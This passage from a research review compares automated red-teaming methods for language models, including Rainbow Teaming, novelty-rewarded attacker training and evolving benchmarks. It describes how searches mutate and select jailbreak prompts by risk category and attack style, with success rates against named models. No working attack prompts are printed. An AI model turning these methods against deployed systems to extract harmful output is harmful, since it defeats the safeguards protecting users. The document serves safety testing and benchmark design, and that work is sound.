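Novelty scores apply to one test at a time. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022), measures the diversity of a whole collection. It needs only the items and a way to measure how similar any two of them are, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The similarities between n items form a table, K. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which show how the variation is spread over independent directions, then:

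Vendi score = exp(−λ₁ ln λ₁ − λ₂ ln λ₂ − … − λₙ ln λₙ)

Any term with an eigenvalue of zero counts as zero. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the result is an effective number of distinct items. It is 1 if all n items are identical and n if they are all completely different.

In the five-model example, the similarity of two prompts is the share of models that give the same result on both. The archive of A, B and C has a Vendi score of 1.86, because B duplicates A and C agrees with them on one model. Adding the reworded copy of A lowers the score to 1.73, while adding the new kind of test instead raises it to 2.55.

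However, the score has the same weaknesses as the similarity measure. Adding the prompt that every model passes raises it to 2.24. Adding the prompt that every model fails raises it to 2.55, the same as adding the new test. Testers should therefore remove unanimous and noisy prompts before calculating the score. They should also report which similarity measure they used, because a collection of reworded prompts could score well on wording but close to 1 on outcome patterns. Scoring large collections is slow because the time needed to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of items.

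### When every model passes

Outcome patterns can guide the search only while some models fail. If every model passes every candidate, no candidate meets the minimal criterion. Some safety benchmarks are already close to this point. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of one set of 1,000 prompts.

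Adding older or weaker models to the panel would restore some variety, but the search would look for differences between models that the tester may no longer care about. Running each prompt more times could reveal rare failures, but would soon require a lot of compute. If a model fails a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, ten runs have only about a 1% chance of catching it.

A graded harm score might also help guide a search. In Munshi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-Mini's scores ranged from about 0.25 to 0.50, even though it never crossed the failure threshold. A search could look for a failure by following these differences, but they may reflect the judges' uncertainty about borderline wording more than any weakness in the model. Labels and embeddings still work when every model passes, so a tester may have to rely on them until a candidate produces a failure.

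### The cost of a panel

Munshi and colleagues allowed their search 15,000 queries per model. Running 15,000 prompts ten times on each of five models would require 750,000 responses, each of which would need to be judged. At five seconds each, these tests would take 43 days to run one after another. The largest set of results that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed has about 467,000 responses, from 82 models on 5,694 items.

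A tester can reduce the number of runs by trying each candidate once on every model and repeating only those with mixed results, though this will miss some rare failures. Spagliardi and colleagues show that a small selection of items can often reproduce a benchmark's ranking of models. Their finding helps little in a search for new items, which have no results to select from until somebody runs them on the panel.

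Using fewer models would save more, provided they are different enough. Of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, 36 were from Alibaba's Qwen family. If related models tend to fail together, a prompt that exploits one quirk of that family could change dozens of results and look very novel. Choosing one or two models from each family would reduce this problem.

The tester also has to keep the archive's results up to date. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's estimated difficulty and power to separate models depend on which models were tested, and so does its outcome pattern. A model can also change while keeping the same name. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested one online model after two months, its results differed on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark, compared with the 2.0% they expected from chance. If the tester compares new prompts with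 the old results, a reworded copy of an old prompt could look novel only because the model has changed.

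## Does selecting for difference give a more varied safety test set?

Researchers could answer this question by running the same search with and without a reward for difference and comparing the prompts it finds, but few have. In most studies of automated red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, researchers mainly try to beat the success rates of earlier methods. They report variety as a secondary result, often using nearly the same measure of variety that the search optimized.

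### A grid of 100 prompts

The first to apply a quality-diversity method to safety prompts were Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play, which makes 100 cells. The search uses three language models. A mutator writes the prompts, a target answers them, and a judge compares the answers. Once the mutator has written a starting set, each round proceeds as follows:

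1. Pick a prompt at random from the grid as the parent.
2. Choose a cell for the new prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
3. Have the mutator rewrite the parent to fit that cell, changing first the risk category and then the style.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the new prompt to the target.
6. Show the judge the target's response next to its response to the cell's current prompt, and keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful one.

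Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first and never checks whether the finished prompt fits it. Samvelyan and colleagues give good reasons for this. A classifier would make mistakes, and a mutator without an assigned cell might neglect whole categories. But a prompt's label then records only the instruction the mutator received, so a full grid is weak evidence that the search has found 100 kinds of prompt.

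After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the grid successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The comparisons between versions of the search may apply better to newer models, although their results could also change against a target that rarely fails.

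### What the similarity filter changed

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search with and without the filter in step 4, three times each. The filter uses BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the runs of words two texts share, and it discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts. They measured the variety of the whole grid with self-BLEU, which compares each prompt with the others, and with three other measures of repetition. On all four, a lower number means more variety.

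| Measure | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU (shared runs of words) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore (similarity of words in context) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio (how far the text shrinks when compressed) | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Both versions had the same 100 cells, so the grid alone did not keep the prompts varied. The categories overlap, so without the filter the search could fill many cells with slight variations of one effective prompt, which is roughly what happened. The filter prevented this but lowered attack success by seven percentage points.

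The near-copies have some value, because the developer will want to know if one trick works whatever the topic. But a few prompts are enough to record that in a suite, and the other 90 or so would add little.

Among studies like Rainbow Teaming, this experiment comes closest to testing whether selecting for difference works, but it has two limitations. First, the filter penalises shared wording, which is mostly what the four measures detect. The filter could still have failed to improve the scores, because it compares a prompt only with its parent and would let through a copy of some other prompt in the grid. BERTScore, the measure least tied to exact wording, also improved, though by less. Second, both versions kept the best prompt in every cell, so the experiment measures the effect of adding the filter to a grid. It has no search for success alone to compare the grid against.

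### Rewriting old prompts or starting afresh

Two other versions of the search tested whether the stored prompts were useful. One wrote every new prompt from scratch. The other rewrote prompts only within their own cells, so a trick found in the fraud category could not be reused in another. Both had lower success rates against Llama 2-chat 7B than the full method.

For the first comparison, Samvelyan and colleagues report diversity figures only for a different task, finding trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B got wrong. The grid had 400 cells, one for each combination of ten topics, four question words and ten lengths. Rewriting stored questions filled 97% of the cells, with a self-BLEU of 0.50. Writing from scratch filled 90%, with a self-BLEU of 0.60, and missed many of the short questions.

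Questions written from scratch were more repetitive than rewritten ones, probably because a language model tends to repeat the same few ideas when given the same instruction, and starting from a different parent question each time pushes it away from them. The filter may also have contributed, because questions written from scratch have no parent to be compared with.

The comparison with PAIR, an earlier method, is less informative. PAIR has a language model revise a prompt until it achieves one particular harmful result. Samvelyan and colleagues gave PAIR the same mutator as their own method and ran both on the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench.

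| | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts generated | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Successes, judged by Llama Guard | 66, across 41 behaviours | 14, across 11 behaviours |
| Successes, judged by JailbreakBench's classifier | 8, across 7 behaviours | 1 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR on every row, but the number of successes depends heavily on the classifier. PAIR also works on one behaviour at a time and has no mechanism for making its prompts differ from each other. If the self-BLEU figures cover all the prompts, PAIR was at a further disadvantage, because each of its prompts could share phrases with twice as many others.

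### Larger archives and smaller grids

Several groups have modified Rainbow Teaming. According to *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Ruby Teaming, also from 2024, added a memory of earlier attacks as a third dimension. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) describes the improvements in efficiency and diversity from Ruby Teaming and a related method, Ferret, as incremental.

RainbowPlus removes the limit of one prompt per cell. The judge estimates the probability that a response is unsafe, and any prompt whose response scores above 0.6 can join its cell. Against the model Ministral-8B, 1,000 rounds produced an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues report that diversity stayed about the same, at roughly 0.84 on a scale where 1 means the prompts share no words.

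Dang and colleagues calculated that Self-BLEU score from only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, because Self-BLEU takes too long to calculate for all 10,418 prompts. The diversity of the other 10,000 or so is unknown. Many could be close variants, because the rule for joining a cell sets a minimum score but, unlike novelty search, doesn't compare a new prompt with those already there.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that ran MAP-Elites against GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small coding model. The grid had 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six ways of disguising the text and six length ranges. The search filled 36 cells (16.7%) and stopped filling new ones around the twentieth generation.

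Mitra takes the plateau as a sign that the budget was large enough. That may be right, but the grid might also have contained many cells that no prompt could fill. The program built each prompt from templates around a single generic request, so strategy and disguise probably determined most of the prompt's length. There are 36 pairs of strategy and disguise, the same as the number of filled cells.

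With so few pairs, an evolutionary search may have been unnecessary. The search tested 30 prompts per generation, for 20 generations on the coding model and 30 generations on each of the others. That makes 600 or 900 prompts per model, enough to try every pair at least 16 times. Mouret and Clune say that in this situation you might as well go through the cells one by one.

The search also had little information about quality. Its judge checked for stock refusal phrases and misjudged about 12% of a sample of 50 responses. Claude never complied, and its highest score under every strategy was 0.4, the score for an ambiguous response, so the scores gave little basis for choosing one prompt over another. Mitra didn't run a random or objective-only search for comparison, so the results can't show whether MAP-Elites produced more variety than a simpler method would have.

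### Success alone, difference and random testing

Sorokin and colleagues did make that comparison, on a much larger scale. Their study covers over a million tests across 18 combinations of task and model. In the safety task, each search had two hours to make one of six language models give an unsafe response, and they repeated every search six times.

The objective-only search evolved combinations of features, such as topic, politeness and slang, and rewarded only failures. The two diversity-guided searches also rewarded a prompt's distance from an archive of earlier failures, and they regularly replaced the weakest prompts with new ones. One drew the replacements at random, while the other drew several candidates for each place and took the one furthest from the archive. The baselines included random testing and a method that systematically covers combinations of four features.

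To compare variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the methods and sorted them into clusters of similar prompts and responses. They then drew equal-sized samples from each method's failures and calculated the share of clusters that each sample included. The failure counts below are averages of the paper's figures for the six models.

| Search | Failures found | Clusters covered by an equal-sized sample |
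|---|---|---|
| Objective-only | 207 | 50% |
| Diversity-guided, random replacements | 115 | 60% |
| Diversity-guided, distant replacements | 120 | 58% |
| Combinations of four features | 83 | 61% |
| Random | 77 | 65% |

Rewarding difference produced more varied failures than rewarding success alone, but over 40% fewer of them. Sorokin and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in the number of failures between these two searches on the safety task, which is hard to reconcile with averages such as 412 and 230 for one model. Random testing, which rewards nothing, produced the most varied failures.

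The contrast is greatest for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Objective-only search found 155 failures, about seven times as many as random testing. But in samples of equal size, its failures covered 25% of the clusters, compared with 54% for random testing and 42% for the better of the two diversity-guided searches. Searching for failures seems to make the results less varied, and rewarding distance only partly reverses this.

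The study also tested assistants that recommend places to drivers. On these, however, the search with distant replacements covered more clusters than random testing, 86% against 82% on an open-source system and 99% against 94% on one from BMW. It also found more failures. On an open-source assistant for controlling a car's windows, lights and heating, random testing covered slightly more, 54% against 50%. Both methods covered an average of 78% across all five systems.

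Equal-sized samples allow a fair comparison of how varied the failures are on average, but they can understate the variety a tester could get from a large collection. Suppose one search finds 200 failures of 12 kinds, with 150 of a single kind, and another finds 80 failures spread evenly over 10 kinds. A random sample of 40 failures from the second search will probably be more varied than one from the first. But a tester who sorts the failures and takes a few of each kind will get more variety from the first search. Sorokin and colleagues' coverage figures apply to testers who add failures to a suite without sorting them.

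The clusters may also divide failures too finely. For the BMW car-control system running on GPT-5, an engineer with seven years' experience with conversational assistants reviewed 20 tests from each cluster. Sorokin and colleagues then merged related clusters on the engineer's advice, leaving six kinds of failure. Nobody reviewed and merged the clusters for the safety task, so some of the difference between 50% and 65% could come from clusters that a person would treat as the same.

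### Protecting unusual prompts

Another way to preserve variety is to sort prompts into groups of similar ones, called species, and choose parents species by species so that one successful family does not take over. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* tested this against Llama 3.1 8B. Four versions combined two ways of judging similarity with two ways of grouping prompts, and a fifth had no species. Each version had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, all starting from the same 50 prompts.

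In every version, the 50 highest-scoring prompts became less diverse in meaning as the search went on, and neither method of grouping consistently slowed this. The number of species was also a poor guide to how varied the prompts were. The version with a median of 89 species did not reliably produce more varied prompts than the others, and another version tied for the highest scores even though it usually ended with two species.

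The version with two species shows how grouping can go wrong. It counted two prompts as similar if a language model classified each as implying the other, and it joined similar prompts in chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong to one species even if A and C have nothing in common. When the researchers tried this on a stored set of 3,139 prompts, over 80% of the prompts assigned to species were off-topic for their species. With sentence embeddings and a similar chaining rule, 1.7% were off-topic.

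Embeddings helped keep the topics varied. In the highest band of scores, the version that combined embeddings with chaining had 21 species, whose best prompts covered 20 topics. The two-species version had 70 ungrouped prompts in that band, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were linked to the same starting prompt. The combined version therefore preserved a wide range of topics even though its best prompts were becoming more alike overall. Whether it kept the search varied depends on whether a tester cares about the range of topics or the overall similarity of the prompts.

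### Rewarding novelty while training an attacker

Many automated attackers generate adversarial prompts with a language model instead of storing a population of them. Researchers train the model by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. If the reward depends only on success, the model tends to repeat itself. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons. Training for the highest reward favours a model that always produces what has worked best, and the reward includes no bonus for unfamiliar prompts.

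The paper's remedy is to add rewards for novelty. In simplified form, the generator's total reward for a prompt x that draws the response y is:

total = R(y) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x) + … − βD

R(y) measures how harmful the response is. Each B measures the prompt's novelty in a different way, for instance by its words or its embedding, and each λ sets how much that kind of novelty counts. D measures how far the generator has drifted from the original language model, and β sets the penalty for that drift. A prompt's novelty falls each time the generator repeats it, so a repeated prompt scores lower even if it still draws equally harmful responses.

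The weights on harm and novelty can change which excuse wins. Suppose the school-play excuse scores 0.9 for harm and, after many repetitions, 0 for novelty, while a new excuse scores 0.5 for harm and 0.6 for novelty. With a single novelty reward weighted at 0.5, the old excuse wins by 0.9 to 0.8. With a weight of 1, the new one wins by 1.1 to 0.9. Pure novelty search would ignore the harm scores and choose the new excuse in both cases.

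*DiveR-CT* (2024), a successor to the curiosity-driven method, is closer to novelty search. It estimates a prompt's novelty from its nearest neighbours, as Lehman and Stanley did for robots, and makes avoiding gibberish a constraint, much like a minimal criterion, instead of another term in the reward. *DiveR-CT* also argues that reinforcement learning can start from nothing, whereas Rainbow Teaming needed prompts written by people. The final version of Rainbow Teaming no longer needs them because its mutator writes the starting set.

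Most of these rewards depend only on the prompt. *RedRFT* (2025) puts five reinforcement-learning methods into one framework, where they differ only in their novelty rewards and constraints. One of the methods, TDiv, rewards a prompt for the diversity of the target's response, which is closer to the original idea of rewarding a robot for where it stops.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gets much of its variety before training begins. A first stage produces a wide range of goals for the attacker, each with its own criteria for success, and training then rewards the attacker for achieving the goal it is given. This should keep the topics varied, but it would not by itself stop the attacker from using the same trick for every goal.

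*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025, since revised) argues against measuring variety by words or embeddings, because prompts can differ in both and still use the same style of attack on the same topic. It also argues against training a single attacker. Its method trains several and rewards each for producing prompts of an assigned risk category and attack style. A MAP-Elites grid stores successful examples for further training. The paper reports 27.63% better coverage than earlier methods, on targets that include GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat.

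But coverage here is measured over those same risk categories and attack styles. The earlier methods weren't rewarded for covering them, so the new one had a built-in advantage. The result confirms that the training worked as intended. It would be stronger evidence of variety if the attackers had also done better on a measure not used in their training, such as clusters of the target's responses.

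### Looking for tests that change the rankings

A tester can also select whole datasets. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, have a language model propose topics, write a small set of questions on each, and use the results to propose harder topics. For tests of knowledge and mathematics, they then choose the dataset with the highest total of three scores. Difficulty is the best model's error rate, separability is how far apart the models' accuracies are, and novelty measures how poorly existing tests predict the models' ranking:

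novelty = 1 − rank correlation(actual accuracies, predicted accuracies)

The predictions come from a regression on the models' results on existing tests. If the regression predicts that five models will rank 1 to 5 and the new dataset swaps only the top two, the Spearman rank correlation is 0.9 and the novelty is 0.1. If the best and worst models swap places instead, the correlation is −0.6 and the novelty is 1.6. This measure is similar to the ranking of walkers in *Enhanced POET*, except that it compares a dataset with a prediction from all the earlier ones together.

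AutoBencher's history questions scored 0.39 for novelty, compared with 0.05 for existing human-written ones. In mathematics the scores were 0.84 and 0.24. One economics dataset, on Fordism, moved Gemini Pro from an average rank of 6 on existing economics tests down to 16. Each run cost about $15. (The paper says its datasets improved on difficulty and separability in every subject, but its results table contradicts this. The multilingual dataset, for example, was much easier than the existing ones.)

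Selecting for novelty can reward noise here too. Each candidate dataset has only 50 questions, so the score of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Models of similar ability will often change rank by chance. AutoBencher guards against this by giving separability a large weight and writing a new, larger dataset on the selected topic.

The search also uses the novelty score only to choose among the 40 or so datasets it has already made. Calculating the score requires results from every model, so the search looks for difficult topics using one model's accuracy instead.

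For safety, AutoBencher leaves out novelty and selects only for attack success rate, provided that the prompts are harmful. It reached 38%, compared with 28% for the existing benchmark HarmBench and 8% for another, XSTest. The study reports no figure for the variety of its safety prompts. Li and colleagues could have applied their formula to refusal rates without changing it, and they name diversity and coverage as goals for future work.

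### Did the studies measure the variety they selected for?

A search will almost always increase the kind of variety it rewards directly, so a more demanding test is whether it also increases other kinds.

| Study | Selected for | Measure of variety | Budget per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Harm in each cell, with a filter on wording | Mostly shared wording | 2,000 rounds | Self-BLEU of 0.42 with the filter, 0.79 without |
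| Dang and colleagues | Harm above a threshold, with many prompts per cell | Shared words, for one prompt per cell | 1,000 rounds | About the same as Rainbow Teaming |
| Mitra | Compliance in each cell | Cells filled in the same grid | 900 prompts (600 for the coding model) | 36 of 216 cells |
| Sorokin and colleagues, safety task | Failure and distance between prompts | Clusters of prompts and responses | 2 hours | 58–60%, against 50% for success alone and 65% for random testing |
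| *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* | Harm, with parents chosen by species | Distance between prompts, by a separate embedding model | 2,000 prompts | Diversity of the best prompts fell in every version |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | Harm in an assigned category and style | Coverage of the same categories and styles | Training of several attackers | 27.63% better than earlier methods |
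| Li and colleagues, history questions | Difficulty, separability and novel rankings | Novelty of rankings | About 40 small datasets | 0.39, against 0.05 for existing tests |

The clearest gains in diversity come from studies that measured the same property they selected for, or one very close to it. Sorokin and colleagues used a more independent measure, because their clusters depend partly on the responses. They found a modest gain over objective-only search and none over random testing. The study of species used an embedding model that was not used to form the species, and found no consistent benefit from either grouping method. These studies differ in so many other ways that the pattern may be a coincidence, but it is still a reason to distrust claims of diversity based on the search's own descriptor.

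Testers can reasonably judge a method by the quality it selects for if that quality is what they want. A dataset that changes the ranking of models is useful in itself, so AutoBencher's novelty score needs less independent evidence than a count of attack styles does. Samvelyan and colleagues' filter is likewise useful even if it only prevents repeated wording, because 99 of the tests in a suite of 100 near-copies are redundant.

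None of the safety studies measured variety by which models fail which prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues came close by running their finished grids on five models. On average, the prompts were about half as successful against other models as against their original target, but the rate varied widely. Prompts evolved against Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded against Mistral 7B 64% of the time, while those evolved against Mistral succeeded against Llama 2 only 1% of the time. The prompts clearly separate some models from others, but success rates alone can't show whether the 100 prompts in a grid all separate them in the same way.

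Comparing the grids made with and without the filter would show whether the filter did more than change the wording. A tester could run both sets of 100 prompts on the five models, each prompt four times per model as in the original experiment, and count the distinct patterns of passes and failures that persist on retesting. This would take 4,000 responses before any retesting, while a single run of the search makes about 224,000 calls to its three models.

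## Does a refreshed suite stay hard once models have been trained on it?

Developers use the prompts a search finds to train models as well as to test them, and one round of training can make a new suite nearly useless. The Rainbow Teaming study provides the clearest evidence of this. The best guides to what happens over many rounds are a mathematical theory of benchmarks that keep growing, experiments on coevolution and recent work on capability tests.

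### One round of training

Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 grids and 1,500 prompts. They held out three grids and used the other twelve for training. They used a larger model to write a safe refusal for each of the 1,200 training prompts, then trained Llama 2-chat 7B to give those refusals. They then tested the trained model on the 300 held-out prompts and ran a new search against it.

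| Test | Judge | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts | GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| 300 held-out prompts | Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| New search of 2,000 rounds | GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |

After the training, the search found less than half as many working prompts with the same budget. The success rate of PAIR, an attack that had supplied none of the training prompts, fell from 14% to zero. The model also kept most of its other abilities. Its score on school mathematics fell from 22.4% to 21.9%, and its score on a measure of helpfulness fell by half a point out of 100.

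But the held-out prompts greatly understated what a new search could find. Only one of the 300 still worked, while the new search found working prompts for about 39 of the 100 cells. A developer who tested only the held-out prompts might have thought the problem was solved.

The held-out prompts were easy for the trained model partly because they resembled the training prompts. All 15 grids came from the same search against the same model and used the same 100 combinations of risk category and attack style, so each held-out prompt shared its combination with twelve training prompts. Holding out whole attack styles instead of whole grids would have been a stricter test.

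The new search also had the advantage of adapting to the trained model, whereas the held-out prompts were ones that had worked on the untrained model. The search spent 2,000 rounds looking for failures, so its 39% is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve with the same tools than to how often the model would fail in ordinary use. A longer search might find more failures.

This experiment compares a stored set of prompts with a new search. Both used the same selection rule, so the results can't show whether prompts chosen for novelty stay hard longer than prompts chosen only for success. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between search and training would make the model even more robust, but they ran only one round.

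### What theory predicts for later rounds

A dynamic benchmark is one that testers keep extending with cases that current models get wrong. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask how much the models trained on such a benchmark can improve. Their basic model repeats three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier on the current data until it errs on at most a small share of them, ε.
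2. Testers find the cases that this classifier gets wrong.
3. Testers mix those failures with the original data and all the earlier failures, and the next round begins.

To decide a case, the classifiers from all the rounds take a majority vote.

The first few rounds help a lot. Suppose ε is 1% and the original data fairly represent all the cases that matter. The first classifier errs on at most 1% of cases. Those failures make up half the data for the second round, so the second classifier, which may err on 1% of its data, gets at most 2% of those failures wrong. The two classifiers therefore share errors on at most 0.02% of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 0.03% for the first and third classifiers and 0.06% for the second and third. A majority vote among the three is wrong only where at least two err, which is at most 0.11% of cases.

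In general, three rounds reduce the guaranteed error from the order of ε to the order of ε². After that the guarantee stops improving. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data, the vote can still err at a rate of ε²/8 on some problems. With ε at 1%, that is one case in 80,000. Later rounds may still reduce the error in practice.

The cause is forgetting. Suppose ε is 5% and testers have combined 20 batches of failures in equal proportions. Each batch is 5% of the data, so a classifier could misclassify one entire batch and still meet its target. Similarly, a chatbot that passes 95% of a large archive of prompts might have lost everything it learned about sick notes.

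Developers normally release their latest model, and the theory guarantees less about that model than about a vote of every model so far. Even if each classifier made no errors on its training data, as many as 20 of them could err on more than 5% of all cases, and the latest could be one of those.

Disagreement about the right answer makes matters worse. Suppose testers label 4% of prompts almost at random because they can't agree whether the chatbot should comply. The chatbot will be marked wrong on about half of these, or 2% of all prompts. If it is also wrong on 1% of the clear cases, about two thirds of the failures that testers collect will be ambiguous prompts. Shirali and colleagues prove that a benchmark built from failures can become concentrated on such cases and stop representing the rest. This is a serious risk for safety suites because borderline requests are common and judges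 often disagree about them.

A more elaborate design reduces the error further, to the order of ε³, by running a three-round benchmark three times and feeding the failures of each combined vote into the next run. But it needs nine rounds of data collection, and according to Shirali and colleagues, no published study of dynamic benchmarks had gone beyond 20.

They also simulated the basic design on two existing datasets, one of small photographs and one of sentence pairs. They kept only the examples that a first classifier got right, so a perfect score was possible, and then repeatedly gave more weight to the examples each new classifier got wrong. The error of the classifiers' vote levelled off above zero on both datasets. Runs that started badly stayed bad despite extra rounds.

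The theory assumes that testers find every kind of failure, developers always reach their target, and a perfect classifier exists. Real conditions are worse, which strengthens the negative results. However, these results concern worst cases and assume that the range of cases never changes. People who attack chatbots invent new kinds of prompt, so a safety developer could keep finding failures long after the point where error levels off in the theory. The theory also covers only cases added because a model fails them, not cases found by searching for novelty.

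### How arms races break down

Two competing populations rarely keep improving each other indefinitely, though evolutionary researchers have long hoped they would. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) reports that experiments of this kind had so far produced no evidence of long-term overall progress. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists the usual failures. The examples in the table show what these could look like when the competitors are a search for prompts and a chatbot that trains on the results.

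| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | One side gets so far ahead that neither has anything to learn from the other | The chatbot declines every prompt, so the search can't tell good candidates from bad ones |
| Cycling | Both sides repeat the same sequence of strategies | Training against the school-play excuse reopens an older excuse, and training against the older one reopens the school play |
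| Forgetting | One side loses its ability to beat an old opponent | The chatbot learns to decline landlords' references and starts forging sick notes again |
| Overspecialisation | One side learns to beat some opponents and neglects the others | The search finds better and better role-play prompts and nothing else |

*Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) explains that disengagement is more likely when the problem favours one side. Cycling is more likely when strategies beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. A small language model writing prompts for a much more capable chatbot is unevenly matched with it, so disengagement seems the greater danger for suites that test the strongest models.

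Two sides that train against each other can cycle through the same strategies without improving, and this can look like progress. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), a team of simulated defenders trained against an adapting attacker, and the defenders' survival time went up and down. The paper treats this as a healthy arms race, in which each dip probably marks a new attack and each recovery a new defence. It also found that when one side stopped adapting, the other soon stopped improving. But cycling would produce the same curve, so to tell the two apart, researchers need to test current defenders against old attackers and old defenders against current attackers.

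A common remedy for forgetting is a hall of fame, which stores the best competitor from each generation. New competitors then face a random selection of these instead of only the latest opponents. Developers could similarly guard against forgetting by rerunning prompts from every earlier version of a suite, including those they had retired because all current models passed them.

### Novelty in a contest between predators and prey

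*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) compared selection for novelty with selection for success in a contest where both sides were evolving. One simulated robot, the predator, had 100 seconds to touch another, the prey, in a small square arena. Novelty depended on four numbers: how long the chase lasted, the average distance between the robots, the robot's average speed and its average distance from the nearest wall. The experiment had five versions, each with 30 runs. The best robots from every run then faced the best opponents from all five versions.

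The predators are roughly comparable to safety tests, and the prey to the models being tested. The variety score below is higher the more evenly a run explored the kinds of behaviour that produced effective predators.

| Predators selected for | Prey selected for | Predators' capture rate | Prey's escape rate | Variety of effective predators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 88% | 50% | 0.49 |
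| Novelty | Success | 88% | 42% | 0.67 |
| Success | Novelty | 92% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Novelty | Novelty | 87% | 37% | 0.62 |
| Novelty, if in the more successful half | Novelty, if in the more successful half | 91% | 48% | 0.70 |

When the prey were evolving for success, selecting predators for novelty made them more varied without making them weaker. Under ordinary selection, 23 of the 30 runs settled mainly on predators that drove around at full speed until they saw the prey and then chased it. Only one run produced predators that waited by a wall, or backed slowly away, and then rushed at prey that came close. These ambushers were about as effective as the chasers. A test set of only chasers would not have revealed the prey's weakness to ambush.

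But more varied predators did not produce better prey. Prey that evolved against novelty-selected predators escaped 42% of the time in the final contests, compared with 50% for prey from the ordinary version. Gomes and colleagues conclude that more varied opponents made no significant difference to a population selected for success. Novelty search may therefore be more useful for finding weaknesses than for removing them through training.

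Selecting both sides purely for novelty gave the weakest robots, because much of the search went into behaviour that was new but ineffective. The minimal criterion in the last row largely avoided this. The robots had tiny neural networks, and the variety score used the same four numbers the search rewarded, so the experiment is only suggestive about language models.

Gomes and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt to prevent disengagement by rewarding competitors whose opponents' scores varied widely. It failed because those competitors were usually not very challenging. Test designers who choose items only by how widely models' scores vary on them could likewise end up with easy items.

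### Tests of capability that evolve

Several recent projects have used language models to evolve harder tasks from old ones, but they all concern capability, not safety. In coding and mathematics, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so researchers can discard invalid tasks in a way that safety testers can't.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) starts with programming problems that models already solve. A language model changes the solution so that the old method no longer works, then writes a new problem and tests to match. The system keeps a problem only if it passes several checks and the target models solve it less often than the original. Between the original and evolved versions, the average success rate of eight models fell from 87.0% to 45.7% on a set of hard problems and from 96.5% to 69.6% on medium problems.

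The selection rule guaranteed some drop in score for the models it used as targets. But GPT-5.5, which was not a target, also dropped from 97.1% to 62.3% on the hard set. The new problems also separated the models better, widening the gap between the best and worst of the eight models from 23 points to 41.

Harder tasks don't always separate models better. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*, evolved tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that browse the web and use tools. GPT-5-Mini's success rate fell from 45.5% on the original tasks to 26.0% after one round and 17.4% after two. But the range of scores across the four models tested also narrowed, from 25.5–45.5% on the original tasks to 13.0–18.8% after two rounds. The percentages imply that the final set had 69 tasks, so the best model solved only four more than the worst. This is close to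 what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, where the top models cluster at a low score.

Not every group of new tasks was harder. On the tasks that GAIA rates most difficult, GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 19.2% to 37.5%, though the 37.5% appears to be three tasks out of eight. None of the models trained on the new tasks between rounds, so the study did not test how long the difficulty would last. Shirali and colleagues mention earlier work in which datasets filtered to remove easy examples saturated faster than ordinary static ones.

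*BenchEvolver* included one round of training. The researchers had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b evolve 586 problems from ones it could already solve, then trained it on them with reinforcement learning. They tested it on 35 evolved problems written by a different model, Gemini-3-Flash.

| Training data | Success on the independently evolved problems |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| 880 original problems | 33.7% |
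| 586 evolved problems | 38.2% |
| Both | 37.3% |

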